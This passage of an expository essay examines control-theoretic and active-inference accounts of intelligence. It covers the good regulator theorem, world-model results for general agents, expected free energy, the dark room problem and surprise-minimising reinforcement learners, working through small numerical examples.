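Touchette and Lloyd prove the limit in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* by treating a controller that has taken a measurement as a blind one that starts with less uncertainty. It can remove what the measurement removed, plus whatever a blind action can remove from the rest. More precisely, the blind term is the largest reduction a blind action can achieve from any starting distribution. The choice of starting distribution matters. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups, and the controller can tip either the first two cups or the last two into a tray. A blind choice reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A sensor that reports which pair holds the ball supplies 1 bit, and the controller can then get the ball into the tray every time, which removes all 2 bits. That is more than 0.5 + 1, but the limit still holds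 because tipping a pair that certainly contains the ball removes 1 bit by itself.

"Reducing uncertainty" can mean learning a system's state or making that state vary less. Reading a thermometer reduces someone's uncertainty about a room's temperature, but the temperature varies as much as before. Touchette and Lloyd similarly distinguish measurement, which reduces entropy only for those who know the result, from control, which requires acting on the system. The regulation account needs both kinds of reduction, and confusing them can make its claim that intelligence reduces uncertainty sound stronger than it is.

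Some systems stay within bounds only if a controller keeps gathering information about them. If uncertainty grows by at least 1 bit per step whatever the controller does, the controller has to gather at least 1 bit per step just to stop it growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic equation whose value jumped about irregularly. From step 50, a controller held the value near a target with small adjustments. When they switched the controller off at step 150, the instability returned at once. A living body similarly has to keep sensing its surroundings.

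The limit is less helpful over long periods. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) points out that the version for many steps is very weak, guaranteeing only that some strategy obeys the limit, because it leaves out how earlier measurements can inform later actions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a related result that the number of signalling events in a living cell limits how well the cell can control fluctuations in its numbers of molecules.

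None of this settles which account is better, because a reward maximiser that needs the coin to show heads gains as much from looking at it as a regulator does.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

Information is more useful if it arrives early. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and the body reacts sooner, so its blood temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby regard correcting an error after it happens as the more primitive method, since it always leaves some variation in the outcome. The cow's early response is an example of allostasis.

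Conant and Ashby then argued that a regulator has to model what it regulates. They defined the best regulator as the one that gives the outcomes the lowest entropy, and assumed that its response can depend on the state of the system. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by using one response more often and the other less, which would make the outcomes more unequal in probability. So the best regulator can vary its response to a given state only if the variation makes no difference to the outcome. Without this pointless variation, it has exactly one response to each state. They called this mapping from states to responses a model, and concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

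The proof shows much less than that. In the greenhouse, the mapping is "shut in mild weather, open in hot weather", which can't be used to forecast tomorrow's temperature. In the cellar, the best mapping may be "do nothing" in every state. Richens, Abel and colleagues make this criticism in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They point out that the theorem establishes that the regulator's behaviour is deterministic, but that behaviour could be the same in every state. The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is also wrong, because they allow that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex".

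In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repair the theorem by redefining success and what counts as a model. They replace low entropy with a "good set" of acceptable states of the environment, the agent's own body or both. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

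A heater warms a room by 1 degree an hour when it is on, and the room cools by 1 degree an hour when it is off. The heater turns off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and the good set is 19 to 21. Once this cycle has begun, the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. An observer can interpret "on" as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20. An hour of heating should then bring the room to 20 or 21. If the sensor reads 21, the heater turns off, and "off" corresponds to the belief "20 or 21", which is true but less precise than it could be. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that stay consistent with what it does and senses, and that imply its goal is always met.

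The theorem proved by Virgo and colleagues covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. This model is trivial, and they do not recommend taking it seriously. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects would have a model that changes with the evidence. Most animals probably fall between the two. Conant and Ashby had recommended that designers start by building a model, but the theorem does not require this. Its proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

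This result fits the regulation account as a description. It defines success as staying within a range and needs no score, and it applies equally to a heater that regulates a room and an animal that regulates itself. The agent's beliefs depend on how an observer chooses to interpret the agent, so the result is not evidence about mechanism.

### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues obtain a much richer model from a stronger assumption. Their agent has to pursue many different goals, each made up of one or more steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act can work out how its environment behaves, including the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.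 The error in that probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by inferring probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: in 100 pulls, the hatch opens more than r times, or it opens at most r times. The agent's actions show which it is pursuing. If r is 20, a competent agent tries for more than 20, and if r is 95, it tries for at most 95. A perfect agent switches when r is about 70, which reveals the probability. For an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, the formula gives an error in the estimated probability of at most 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001.

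Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

By contrast, an agent that only has to open the hatch on its next move needs to know that the lever is more likely to work than the handle, but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it is optimal. A simple thermostat can therefore do its job without a world model.

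The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments the agent can only partly observe. The theorem also proves only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues decoded maze maps from a language model but couldn't be sure whether it used them to plan.

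This is the most useful of these results for comparing the two accounts. It starts from the optimisation account, assuming that an agent does nearly as well as possible at whatever goal it has, and concludes that the agent has learned to predict its world, which the regulation account puts at the centre of intelligence. So a general optimiser has to learn to predict, but the proof doesn't show that prediction is its purpose. The theorem would not cover an animal that kept one variable in range by reflex. An animal that has to find food, water and shelter in changing conditions is much closer to the kind of agent it describes, and Richens and colleagues add that an animal which could die at the first failure has to be competent without practice.

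### Where do the bounds come from?

The main objection to the regulation account is that it takes as given a list of variables and an acceptable range for each. Ashby chose the limits at which the homeostat's switches moved. He also explained that shifting the limits changes the goal, for example from keeping a variable between 0 and 5 to keeping it between 15 and 20. Conant and Ashby's theorem needs no range, but only because any steady outcome counts as a success, including the greenhouse at 50 degrees. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, an observer picks the good set. If someone has to supply the goal each time, the regulation account explains goals no better than a utility function does.

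Its defenders can reply that survival determines the list. A mammal has to regulate its blood temperature because it dies if its blood gets too hot or too cold, whatever any observer thinks. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might be all the states in which the system still exists. Ashby thought natural selection could build in the ranges. A mutation that made an animal change its behaviour shortly before a vital variable reached its limit would improve the animal's chances of survival, and later mutations could add to it.

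To stay within its bounds, a system needs a warning before it reaches a limit, and having survived so far does not guarantee that it will get one. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. At the age of one she had broken and dislocated her arm without complaint, and her mother sometimes smelled burning and found her leaning against a hot stove. She lacked the signals that keep other people away from the same bodily limits.

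The reply is convincing for variables such as temperature and blood sugar, but weaker as a general account of where goals come from. If existing were all that mattered, a stone that lasts for millions of years would be an excellent regulator, with the same trivial model as the doorstop. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and then dies, which makes sense as a way of leaving offspring but not as a way of staying within viability bounds. The need to survive also doesn't determine what an animal does when it is in no danger, since many different actions would keep it alive. And a robot has no evolutionary history to supply its ranges, so a designer who tells it to keep its battery between 20% and 80% has chosen its goal, just as one who writes a reward function does.

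## How does active inference turn prediction into action?

The free energy principle is an attempt to explain where a regulator's bounds come from by deriving what an organism seeks from the fact that it persists. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it about twenty years ago as an account of the brain, and later extended it to any system that keeps its structure over time. Active inference is the theory of action that developed from it.

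### From persistence to free energy

A living lizard is usually warm, so its skin usually senses warmth. More generally, an organism that stays alive spends nearly all its time in a few of the states its body could physically be in, so its sensations have low entropy. Since entropy is average surprisal, the organism's observations will have low surprisal on average under a model whose probabilities match how often they occur. An organism that often senses things improbable for its kind is probably dying.

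*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) follows Friston in making three assumptions to turn this into mathematics. The organism and its surroundings change according to a fixed rule plus random noise. In the long run, the share of time they spend in each state becomes stable. A boundary called a Markov blanket separates inside from outside, which affect each other only through what the organism senses and does. Given these assumptions, one part of the organism's motion carries its internal states and actions towards more probable combinations, which have lower surprisal. The other part circulates without changing how probable any state is.

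Suppose the lizard's generative model gives a probability of 0.9 to being in the sun and 0.1 to being in the shade. In the sun its skin reads "warm" 95% of the time, and in the shade it reads "cold" 80% of the time. The skin now reads "cold". The model gives this reading a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125, so its surprisal is 2.08 nats.

That sum had only two terms because the model had only two possible causes. De Vries gives the example of a model with 80 parameters, each with ten possible values, for which the sum has 10^80 terms. Variational free energy avoids it. For an observation o and any belief q about the hidden state s, it is:

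F = average under q of [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = −ln p(o) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s given o))

An agent can calculate the first expression from its belief and its model, without summing over every cause. The second expression has the same value and consists of the surprisal plus the KL divergence between the agent's belief and the belief that Bayes' rule would give. This divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal.

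If the lizard goes on believing that it is in the sun with probability 0.9, its free energy is 2.72. Perception reduces free energy by changing that belief. Lowering the probability to 0.36, as Bayes' rule requires, brings free energy down to 2.08, the lowest any belief can achieve. Action can reduce it further by changing the world, and so what the lizard senses. If the lizard moves and its skin registers "warm", the surprisal under the same model is only 0.13.

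The example also reveals a difficulty. After a long cold season, the lizard might learn that it is in the shade 90% of the time. "Cold" would then have a surprisal of 0.32 and "warm" one of 1.29, so the lizard could lower its free energy by avoiding the sun. Something has to protect the expectation of warmth from the evidence. (The better-known version of this difficulty asks why such an animal would not simply stay in a dark room.)

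### A principle, a theory of the brain and a design for agents

The literature often conflates three things that need different kinds of support. The principle itself is mathematics about systems that meet the assumptions above. Interpreting such a system's internal states as beliefs about the outside world is an extra step, which de Vries says the dynamics do not require. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston calls the brain's activity mathematically equivalent to inference at a suitable scale. He compares this with treating the moon as a sphere, which is exact enough for an astronomer tracking its orbit but not for someone who wants to land there. *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference* (2024) also presents the principle as a way to model an object's dynamics "as if" they were inference.

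Predictive processing is the theory that the cortex has a generative model, which predicts incoming signals and learns from its errors. For example, someone who expects a falling ball to bounce but sees it land with a thud will expect something different next time. Friston notes that predictive coding, the best-known version, follows from the free energy principle only with three added approximations. Evidence that the cortex works differently would therefore count against predictive processing but not against the principle.

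The sense of active inference that matters most for comparing the two accounts is a design for an agent. A programmer writes a generative model and a preference distribution, and the program computes which plan is best. Such a program could be useful even if no brain worked like it. The brain might also predict its inputs all the time but choose its actions by some other method.

### Scoring a plan

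To plan, an agent needs a score for observations it has not yet made. Active inference uses expected free energy, G:

G(plan) = −average of ln P(o) − average of KL(q(s given o) ‖ q(s))

The averages are over the observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan. P is the preference distribution, which gives a high probability to outcomes that the agent wants, so the first term is low when the plan is likely to lead to those outcomes. The second term contains the information gain, which measures how far the agent expects the observation to change its belief about the hidden state. Because of the minus sign, a larger information gain lowers G, and the best plan is the one with the lowest G.

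*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning. This deals with the lizard's difficulty as long as learning about the weather does not change P. But "belief" then refers both to what the agent forecasts and to what it wants.

### A cue or a gamble

An animal stands at a fork, with food equally likely to be in the left arm or the right. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave. It can instead visit a light whose colour shows which arm has the food. The preference distribution gives 0.8 to finding food, 0.05 to finding none and 0.15 to the neutral outcome of being at the light, whichever colour it shows. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) uses the same arrangement, known as a T-maze, as a classic test of information seeking.

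Plans are easier to compare by −G, where higher is better. If the animal gambles on an arm, its average log preference is half of ln 0.8 plus half of ln 0.05, or −1.61. Gambling also reveals which of two equally likely places holds the food, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, for a total of −0.92. Going to the light gives the same information but has a log preference of −1.90, for a total of −1.20. An animal that looks only one step ahead therefore gambles.

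Over two steps, the animal can see the light and then go to the food. The second step has a log preference of −0.22 and no information gain, because the animal already knows where the food is. The plan's total score is −1.43. An animal that gambles has to spend the second step in the same arm, and its total is −2.53.

| Score (higher is better) | Gamble | Cue first |
|---|---|---|
| One step | −0.92 | −1.20 |
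| Two steps | −2.53 | −1.43 |
| Two steps, preferences only | −3.22 | −2.12 |
| Two steps, ignoring what the animal will learn | −1.83 | −2.12 |

De Vries lets the designer decide whether an agent takes the best plan or picks at random, with better plans more likely to be chosen. If each plan's probability is proportional to e^(−G), and the animal considers only visiting the light first or gambling on either side, it visits the light first 60% of the time and gambles on each side 20% of the time.

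The third row of the table leaves out the information term, and the cue is still the best choice. A planner that maximises only reward, with log preferences as the rewards, would also look at the light, because looking leads to food. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar game as one that defeats agents based on standard decision theory, on the grounds that every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. This is true of sequences fixed in advance, such as "light, then left", but not of "light, then whichever side it shows", which a competent decision theorist would consider. The paper acknowledges that existing reinforcement learning methods plan in this way.

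The fourth row shows what happens when an active inference agent does not plan like this. The most common version of expected free energy scores a fixed sequence of actions, without letting the first observation change the beliefs used for the second step, as Wei (2024) explains in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. The animal therefore treats its second step as another 50/50 gamble, even in plans where it sees the light first, and counts the same information twice. It prefers to gamble at once. *Sophisticated Inference* corrects this by working out, for each possible observation, what the agent would then believe and the best next action given that belief. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) finds that, under ideal conditions, the standard version maximises reward only one step ahead, while this recursive version does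 so over any finite number of steps.

Wei proves that the information term partly makes up for ignoring future learning. A planner that doesn't foresee how it will use information can still do fairly well if it is rewarded for gaining information for its own sake. The term doesn't help in this example because it gives gambling and looking at the light the same credit. If the food were sometimes missing from the correct arm, a gamble would reveal less than the light does, and the term would give more credit to looking at the light.

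In their 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues argue that an agent cannot learn to be curious, because the value of an observation depends on beliefs that keep changing. The light is worth visiting only until the animal has seen its colour, so no fixed value for that place could be right both before and after the visit. But a value assigned to the place and the animal's current beliefs together could be right both times, and the reward planner above uses such values.

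### Where does the information term come from?

Friston and others usually justify expected free energy as follows. If everything about an organism tends to minimise free energy, this includes whatever determines its plans. It must therefore expect to choose plans that will minimise free energy in the future, or it would not be the kind of system that the principle describes. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this argument does not settle which formula measures the free energy of the future. They compare two:

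- Free energy of the future: average of [ln q(s given o) − ln P(o, s)]
- Expected free energy: average of [ln q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

The first formula uses the belief the agent will have after the observation, as variational free energy does, while the second uses the belief it has beforehand. They differ by exactly the information gain, so one can obtain expected free energy by explicitly subtracting the information gain from the first formula.

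Millidge and colleagues consider the first formula the natural extension. Like variational free energy, it is an upper bound on surprisal, so reducing it forces surprisal down. Expected free energy is normally a lower bound. For the gamble, the average surprisal under the preference distribution is 1.61 and the expected free energy is 0.92. An agent can reduce the expected free energy by learning more, without reducing the average surprisal.

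They also conclude that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because it penalises any change of belief. This seems a little too strong for the cue example. The preferences in that example are over observations, and the animal's inferences are exact, so an informative observation improves the formula's accuracy term by as much as it increases the penalty. These changes cancel, leaving the average log preference, as in the third row of the table. An animal that used this formula and planned ahead would still visit the light, but it would not value information for its own sake.

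Millidge and colleagues propose using the KL divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. This contains the same information gain and becomes variational free energy once the observation has arrived, so one formula serves for both perception and planning. In the cue example, it gives the same scores as expected free energy. Where observations are noisy, it also attracts the agent to places where the outcome is hard to predict even for someone who knows the hidden state. That is a strange goal to give an agent, and a designer might reasonably prefer expected free energy.

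Another problem is that expected free energy has several definitions. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) examine four in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. One is the sum of information gain and preferred outcomes given above. Another adds "risk", the divergence between predicted and preferred observations, to "ambiguity", how uncertain observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. For the gamble, the risk is 0.92 and the ambiguity is zero, so these two definitions agree. A third measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, and the fourth rearranges the third.

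Champion and colleagues ask whether all four versions follow from a single definition. Starting from risk over observations, they recover the others, two of them only as upper bounds, but they find no rigorous justification for that starting point. They can justify starting from risk over hidden states by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states, but they then recover only the fourth version. This leaves the most commonly quoted formula, which has a separate term for information, without a justification.

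Their derivations also limit the preferences an agent can have. Suppose a machine has two states, and a lamp shows the correct state 60% of the time. Someone who prefers to see green with probability 0.8 cannot express this as a preference about the machine's state, because even a machine always in the green state shows green only 60% of the time. Solving the equations gives the two states probabilities of 2 and −1. Champion and colleagues stress that working programs avoid the problem by defining preferences over either states or observations. The problem arises when someone treats the two definitions as interchangeable.

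*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) gives Friston's own derivation of expected free energy, which starts from physics and uses the most likely paths of a certain class of systems. Champion and colleagues explain that the four versions coincide there, but only if random fluctuations are negligible and observations reveal the state almost perfectly. Ambiguity is then zero, but Friston's group keeps the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. The animal at the fork does not meet the second condition, because it sees the same thing at the start whichever side the food is on. The derivation is therefore weakest when agents most need to seek information.

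Another recent approach keeps variational free energy unchanged and modifies the agent's model. De Vries adds two "epistemic priors". One makes plans more probable if they keep many future states open, and the other makes states more probable if they produce clear observations. Minimising ordinary variational free energy in this enlarged model gives expected free energy, plus a penalty for departing from what the agent has learned about the world. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) proves a similar result that also covers uncertainty about the model's parameters. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends this result and adds a correction, because free energy otherwise rewards an agent for choosing its actions at random.

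De Vries concludes that planning by expected free energy needs no new principle. The mathematics supports this in that one procedure is enough. But the agent seeks information because the designer gave it priors that favour informative plans, and these priors are unusual because they depend on the agent's own current beliefs. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) objects that what an agent is supposed to achieve should not count as prior knowledge. It replaces the priors with a constraint on information, whose influence on the plan can fall to zero when the agent doesn't need it.

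There are now several ways to arrive at expected free energy, and each seems to need an assumption beyond persistence. Needing an extra assumption matters little to an engineer, who can adopt any objective that works, but it matters more for the regulation account because one attraction of the free energy principle was that curiosity would follow from staying alive.

### Is the principle a tautology?

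Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, observe that writers have called the free energy principle a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls it an unfalsifiable tautology, and points out that Friston and other proponents agree. Byrnes accepts the falsifiable claim that the cortex predicts its inputs, but he objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. He argues that one could derive anything the principle implies from its premises without mentioning it, so the only question is whether using it helps.

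Mathematical truths can be very helpful. Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is also a tautology in this sense, but Byrnes finds that physicists who try to avoid it end up proving it again. But he has never found a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to discuss in terms of free energy. In *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Beren Millidge makes a milder comparison, to the principle of least action. Physicists can probably describe any law of motion with some version of that principle, so it too is impossible to falsify completely, yet it has been very successful.

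Byrnes's best example is the thermostat, with its set point again treated as a prediction. He asks what happens if two thermostats control one heater, which comes on only when both call for heat. If they are set to 18 and 20 degrees, the room stays at about 18, because above that the lower-set thermostat stops calling for heat. If either thermostat can switch the heater on, the room stays at about 20. This takes seconds to work out if we think of the thermostats as switches. Treating them as predictors adds the step of finding out what the pair "predicts", and the easiest way to do that is to think about the switches. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* argues, more harshly, that active inference is ordinary feedback control under a new name.

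Roman Leventov answers Byrnes point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He doesn't dispute that engineers should think of thermostats as feedback systems. But he argues that control theory gives a very incomplete picture of systems that nobody designed part by part, such as brains and trained neural networks, and that a general framework is most useful for comparing such systems. He also endorses the comparison with Noether's theorem. Scientists use a principle to build models of particular systems, and they test those models rather than the principle itself.

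This is a fair defence of having a general principle, but it doesn't meet Byrnes's request for an example where free energy made something about the brain easier to see. Leventov offers an experiment in which cultured neurons learned to play the video game Pong, but concedes that one could explain the result without the principle. The charge of tautology is only partly right, because whether a particular animal meets the principle's assumptions is an empirical question. One of these assumptions, a steady state, is doubtful for an animal that grows, breeds once and dies. Leventov notes that newer versions of the principle, which describe paths through time, drop this assumption.

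The two also disagree about a lizard that moves between sun and shade. Byrnes supposes it learns from rewards for getting warmer or cooler, and sees no benefit in redescribing this as predicting a constant body temperature. Leventov answers that nobody has established that the lizard learns from rewards either, and that scientists should find out which algorithm better predicts its behaviour. I think Leventov is right, but his answer treats active inference as a specific hypothesis about lizards, which it can't be if it is a tautology.

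Byrnes has a more specific objection to combining perception and action. When a prediction fails, the brain finds out what it should have predicted, but a failed action doesn't show it which action would have worked. Learning to predict and learning to act therefore need at least partly different algorithms. Leventov accepts that the algorithms may be separate but also wants to study the combined system, since perception exists to guide action. These positions are compatible because Byrnes's argument is about the mechanism, and a single equation may still describe what the whole system achieves.

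Byrnes adds that people can want things they do not expect and expect things they do not want. This is a strong objection to any version of active inference in which one distribution has to represent both forecasts and preferences, as in the lizard's model after the cold season. It is much weaker against designs that keep the two separate, as Champion and colleagues recommend, but those designs have a component that works very much like a utility function.

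Leventov concedes that much of the literature "papers over" the step from the free energy principle to active inference. As he reads it, the principle concerns beliefs about the present, whereas an agent also needs beliefs about the future, including its goals. He therefore prefers to treat active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. This view fits with the trouble others have had deriving expected free energy, and it means that the truth of the principle is no evidence for active inference.

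Active inference then has to succeed as a hypothesis in its own right, and it makes predictions that could fail. *Sophisticated Inference* states that its agents seek information beyond what their task requires. In the formula for G, resolving uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities is worth 0.69, the same as doubling an outcome's preference probability. Suppose an animal's preferences are 0.5 for one seed and 0.3 for another, and choosing the second also reveals a hidden bead that is equally likely to be black or white and irrelevant to everything else. An active inference agent that represents the bead's colour as a hidden state should take the second seed, at least the first time, whereas a planner that values only the seeds should take the first seed. As with rewards, the experimenter would have to measure the preferences beforehand, in separate choices.

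## Why would a system that avoids surprise ever explore?

An animal in a dark, silent room can predict almost perfectly what it will see and hear next. If animals act only to reduce surprise, they should look for such a room and stay there until they starve. This is the dark room problem, the best-known objection to the regulation account. It is hardest to answer for exploration, because an animal that goes somewhere new accepts surprises it could have avoided.

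### What the animal expects

In 2012, Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the problem as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, posed a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, an animal does best to block out sensation altogether. If it depends on how the animal interprets the world, almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, so the claim that animals avoid surprise becomes true by definition.

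Friston replied that surprise depends on the animal's own model. Suppose an animal outdoors sees bright light 60% of the time, dim light 35% and darkness 5%, and its model gives the same probabilities. Its average surprisal outdoors is 0.82 nats. In the dark room its sensations don't vary, so their entropy is zero, but under its model each moment of darkness has a surprisal of 3.00 nats. The animal should therefore leave to reduce its surprisal. Some animals do live in caves, and Friston explains that evolution has given them models that give darkness a high probability.

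This answer works only if learning doesn't change the model much. Like the lizard after its long cold season, an animal that stayed in the room long enough would come to expect darkness, and going outside would then surprise it more than staying.

Friston's defence is that evolution also shapes the model, and a species that cannot survive in dark rooms won't evolve to expect them. He called this a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection. The defence explains why few species stay in the dark until they starve, but not how an individual animal keeps its expectations during a long stay in a dark room, or why a well-fed animal explores. The philosopher Clark was sympathetic but worried that the principle was compatible with too many ways of life.

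### Are optimistic predictions desires?

Eight years later, the psychologists Sun and Firestone argued in *The Dark Room Problem* that the usual replies fail. One reply is that hunger would drive a person out of the room. But the philosopher Colin Klein had pointed out that hunger in a room without food is easy to predict, since it gets steadily worse until the person dies. His objection works if "predict" means "forecast", but not if it means "treat as normal for one's kind", because hunger is then surprising however easily one can foresee it. The defence needs this second meaning, which is already close to a preference.

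Friston replied that people do not expect to occupy dark rooms. Sun and Firestone consider this either false, because people may make no such predictions about themselves, or trivial, because it could explain anything. One could equally say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had similarly explained talking to oneself as "self-reinforcement", and Noam Chomsky objected that the term, used this way, explained nothing. Glukhov makes much the same complaint about rewards that grow to fit the behaviour, so both accounts can become trivial.

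Sun and Firestone also ask why a thirsty person who predicts drinking should drink, when it may be easier to drop the prediction. One possible reply is that evidence cannot change the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty", but this makes it hard to explain how anyone manages to fast.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that animals have optimistic predictions, such as adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and hold them with varying precision, or confidence. Suppose an animal predicts a blood sugar level of 5 and its senses indicate 3. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the senses, the combined estimate is 4.8, so the animal barely revises its prediction and has to eat to remove the mismatch. If the senses have nine times the precision of the prediction, the estimate is 3.2 and the animal accepts that it is short of sugar. On this view, hunger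 strikers temporarily give more precision to a political expectation than to the expectation of being fed.

This accounts for fasting but raises the question of what sets the precision. Van de Cruys and his co-authors mention innate bodily needs, habits and learning from other people, but an ordinary theory of desire could use the same list. The blood sugar example also shows a drawback, since an animal that really believed its level was 4.8 would be wrong about its own body when accuracy mattered most.

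A second letter, *Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, argues that leaving the room increases prediction error now, but what the animal learns outside can reduce it later. An agent that minimises expected free energy therefore seeks information, and Seth and his co-authors say that this follows from the mathematics without any ad hoc addition. That is doubtful, because earlier the same year three of the four had argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the most natural way to extend free energy into the future does not reward information.

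Sun and Firestone answered both letters in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Nobody's blood sugar would fall there, yet most people would want to leave. A defender of the theory can add optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes, but an ascetic would be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation. What counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, so the theory still relies on the desires it was supposed to replace.

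Pessimistic predictions are also a problem for the idea that people act to make their predictions come true. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to stop them, but on this idea they would drink more. Like Byrnes's objection, this counts mainly against theories that use a single state for both wanting and expecting.

Sun and Firestone object to Seth and colleagues' appeal to "the long run", which they say could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also doubt that the prospect of better predictions explains why people replay a favourite song, or why a terminally ill patient finally takes an exciting trip. Seth and colleagues had already conceded that their approach might not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

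*The Problems with Prediction* separates the question of why animals don't avoid all stimulation from the question of why they explore and play. It treats the appeal to an animal's own model as the standard answer to the first question, and a reasonable one. Optimistic predictions also answer the first question, but they only explain why the animal would go as far as the Homeostatic Room. If it goes further because it expects itself to explore, the exploration is already in its priors. Information gain is the only reply that explains exploration by something else, the animal's ignorance of what is outside. It also implies that interest should fade as a place becomes familiar. People still enjoy a favourite song they know well, which is a counterexample to information gain as a theory of all motivation, but not as a theory of exploration.

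These replies all concern what the animal minimises. In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter on the exchange, Klein (2020) asks whether a brain that works by correcting predictions would be fast enough. In the standard form of the theory, lower levels of the brain send up only the error in the prediction they received. Suppose someone opens the front door and sees an elephant, which the brain has to identify among 1,024 possible objects. If the error signal shows only whether a guess is right, the brain needs about 500 guesses on average. An error signal that identified the elephant at once would need 10 bits, and 10 bits are enough to identify it without any prediction. Klein accepts that error signals work well in some systems, including the control of movement. Sending only errors can also greatly reduce signalling when predictions are usually right, because most messages are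 then very short. Klein's argument is strongest when the error is large and time is short, as when an animal faces a lion.

### Agents that get reward for familiar states

Experiments with artificial agents can show what surprise minimisation achieves without a list of optimistic predictions. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built a reinforcement learner whose reward is the log of the probability its model gave to the state it has just reached. In the basic version, the model learns only from states the agent has visited in the current episode (one run of the task), so the agent can influence what becomes familiar.

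Their example is a robot that can build a shelter from changeable weather. Suppose its model counts how often each state occurs, starting at one for each of four kinds of weather and for the inside of the shelter. After ten steps outdoors, the first step inside has a probability of 1/15 and earns a reward of −2.71, while another step in the weather would earn about −1.5. The reward rises to −1.34 by the fifth step inside and −0.13 by the hundredth. A robot that plans far enough ahead will enter the unfamiliar shelter despite the low initial reward, because later rewards are higher.

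In Tetris, where falling blocks fill the board unless the player clears rows, the trained agent played almost perfectly, as well as an agent trained with a penalty for losing. In two games based on the shooter Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Novelty-seeking agents did badly on the same tasks. They made increasingly varied patterns of blocks in Tetris instead of clearing rows, and they jumped off the cliff.

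In a task that tested exploration directly, enemies chased the agent through a maze, and it could escape to a safe room through doors whose positions changed in each episode. The surprise minimiser did not explore enough to discover the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited states, it learned to search for the doors, which increased surprise early in the episode but greatly reduced it later. This partly supports Seth's argument. Minimising long-run surprise can justify a search once the agent has learned that searching reduces later surprise, but here the agent needed a separate bonus for novelty to learn that.

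The successes also depend on what Berseth and colleagues call unstable environments, which become disordered unless the agent acts. They measured instability by comparing the entropy of each agent's states with that of random play. In Tetris, the surprise minimiser lowered the entropy by 11.9 and a novelty seeker raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, the surprise minimiser lowered it by 2.9 and the novelty seeker raised it by 17.2. Random play in Berzerk was already fairly orderly, so a surprise minimiser had little disorder to reduce, and the researchers expected their method to perform poorly on most Atari games.

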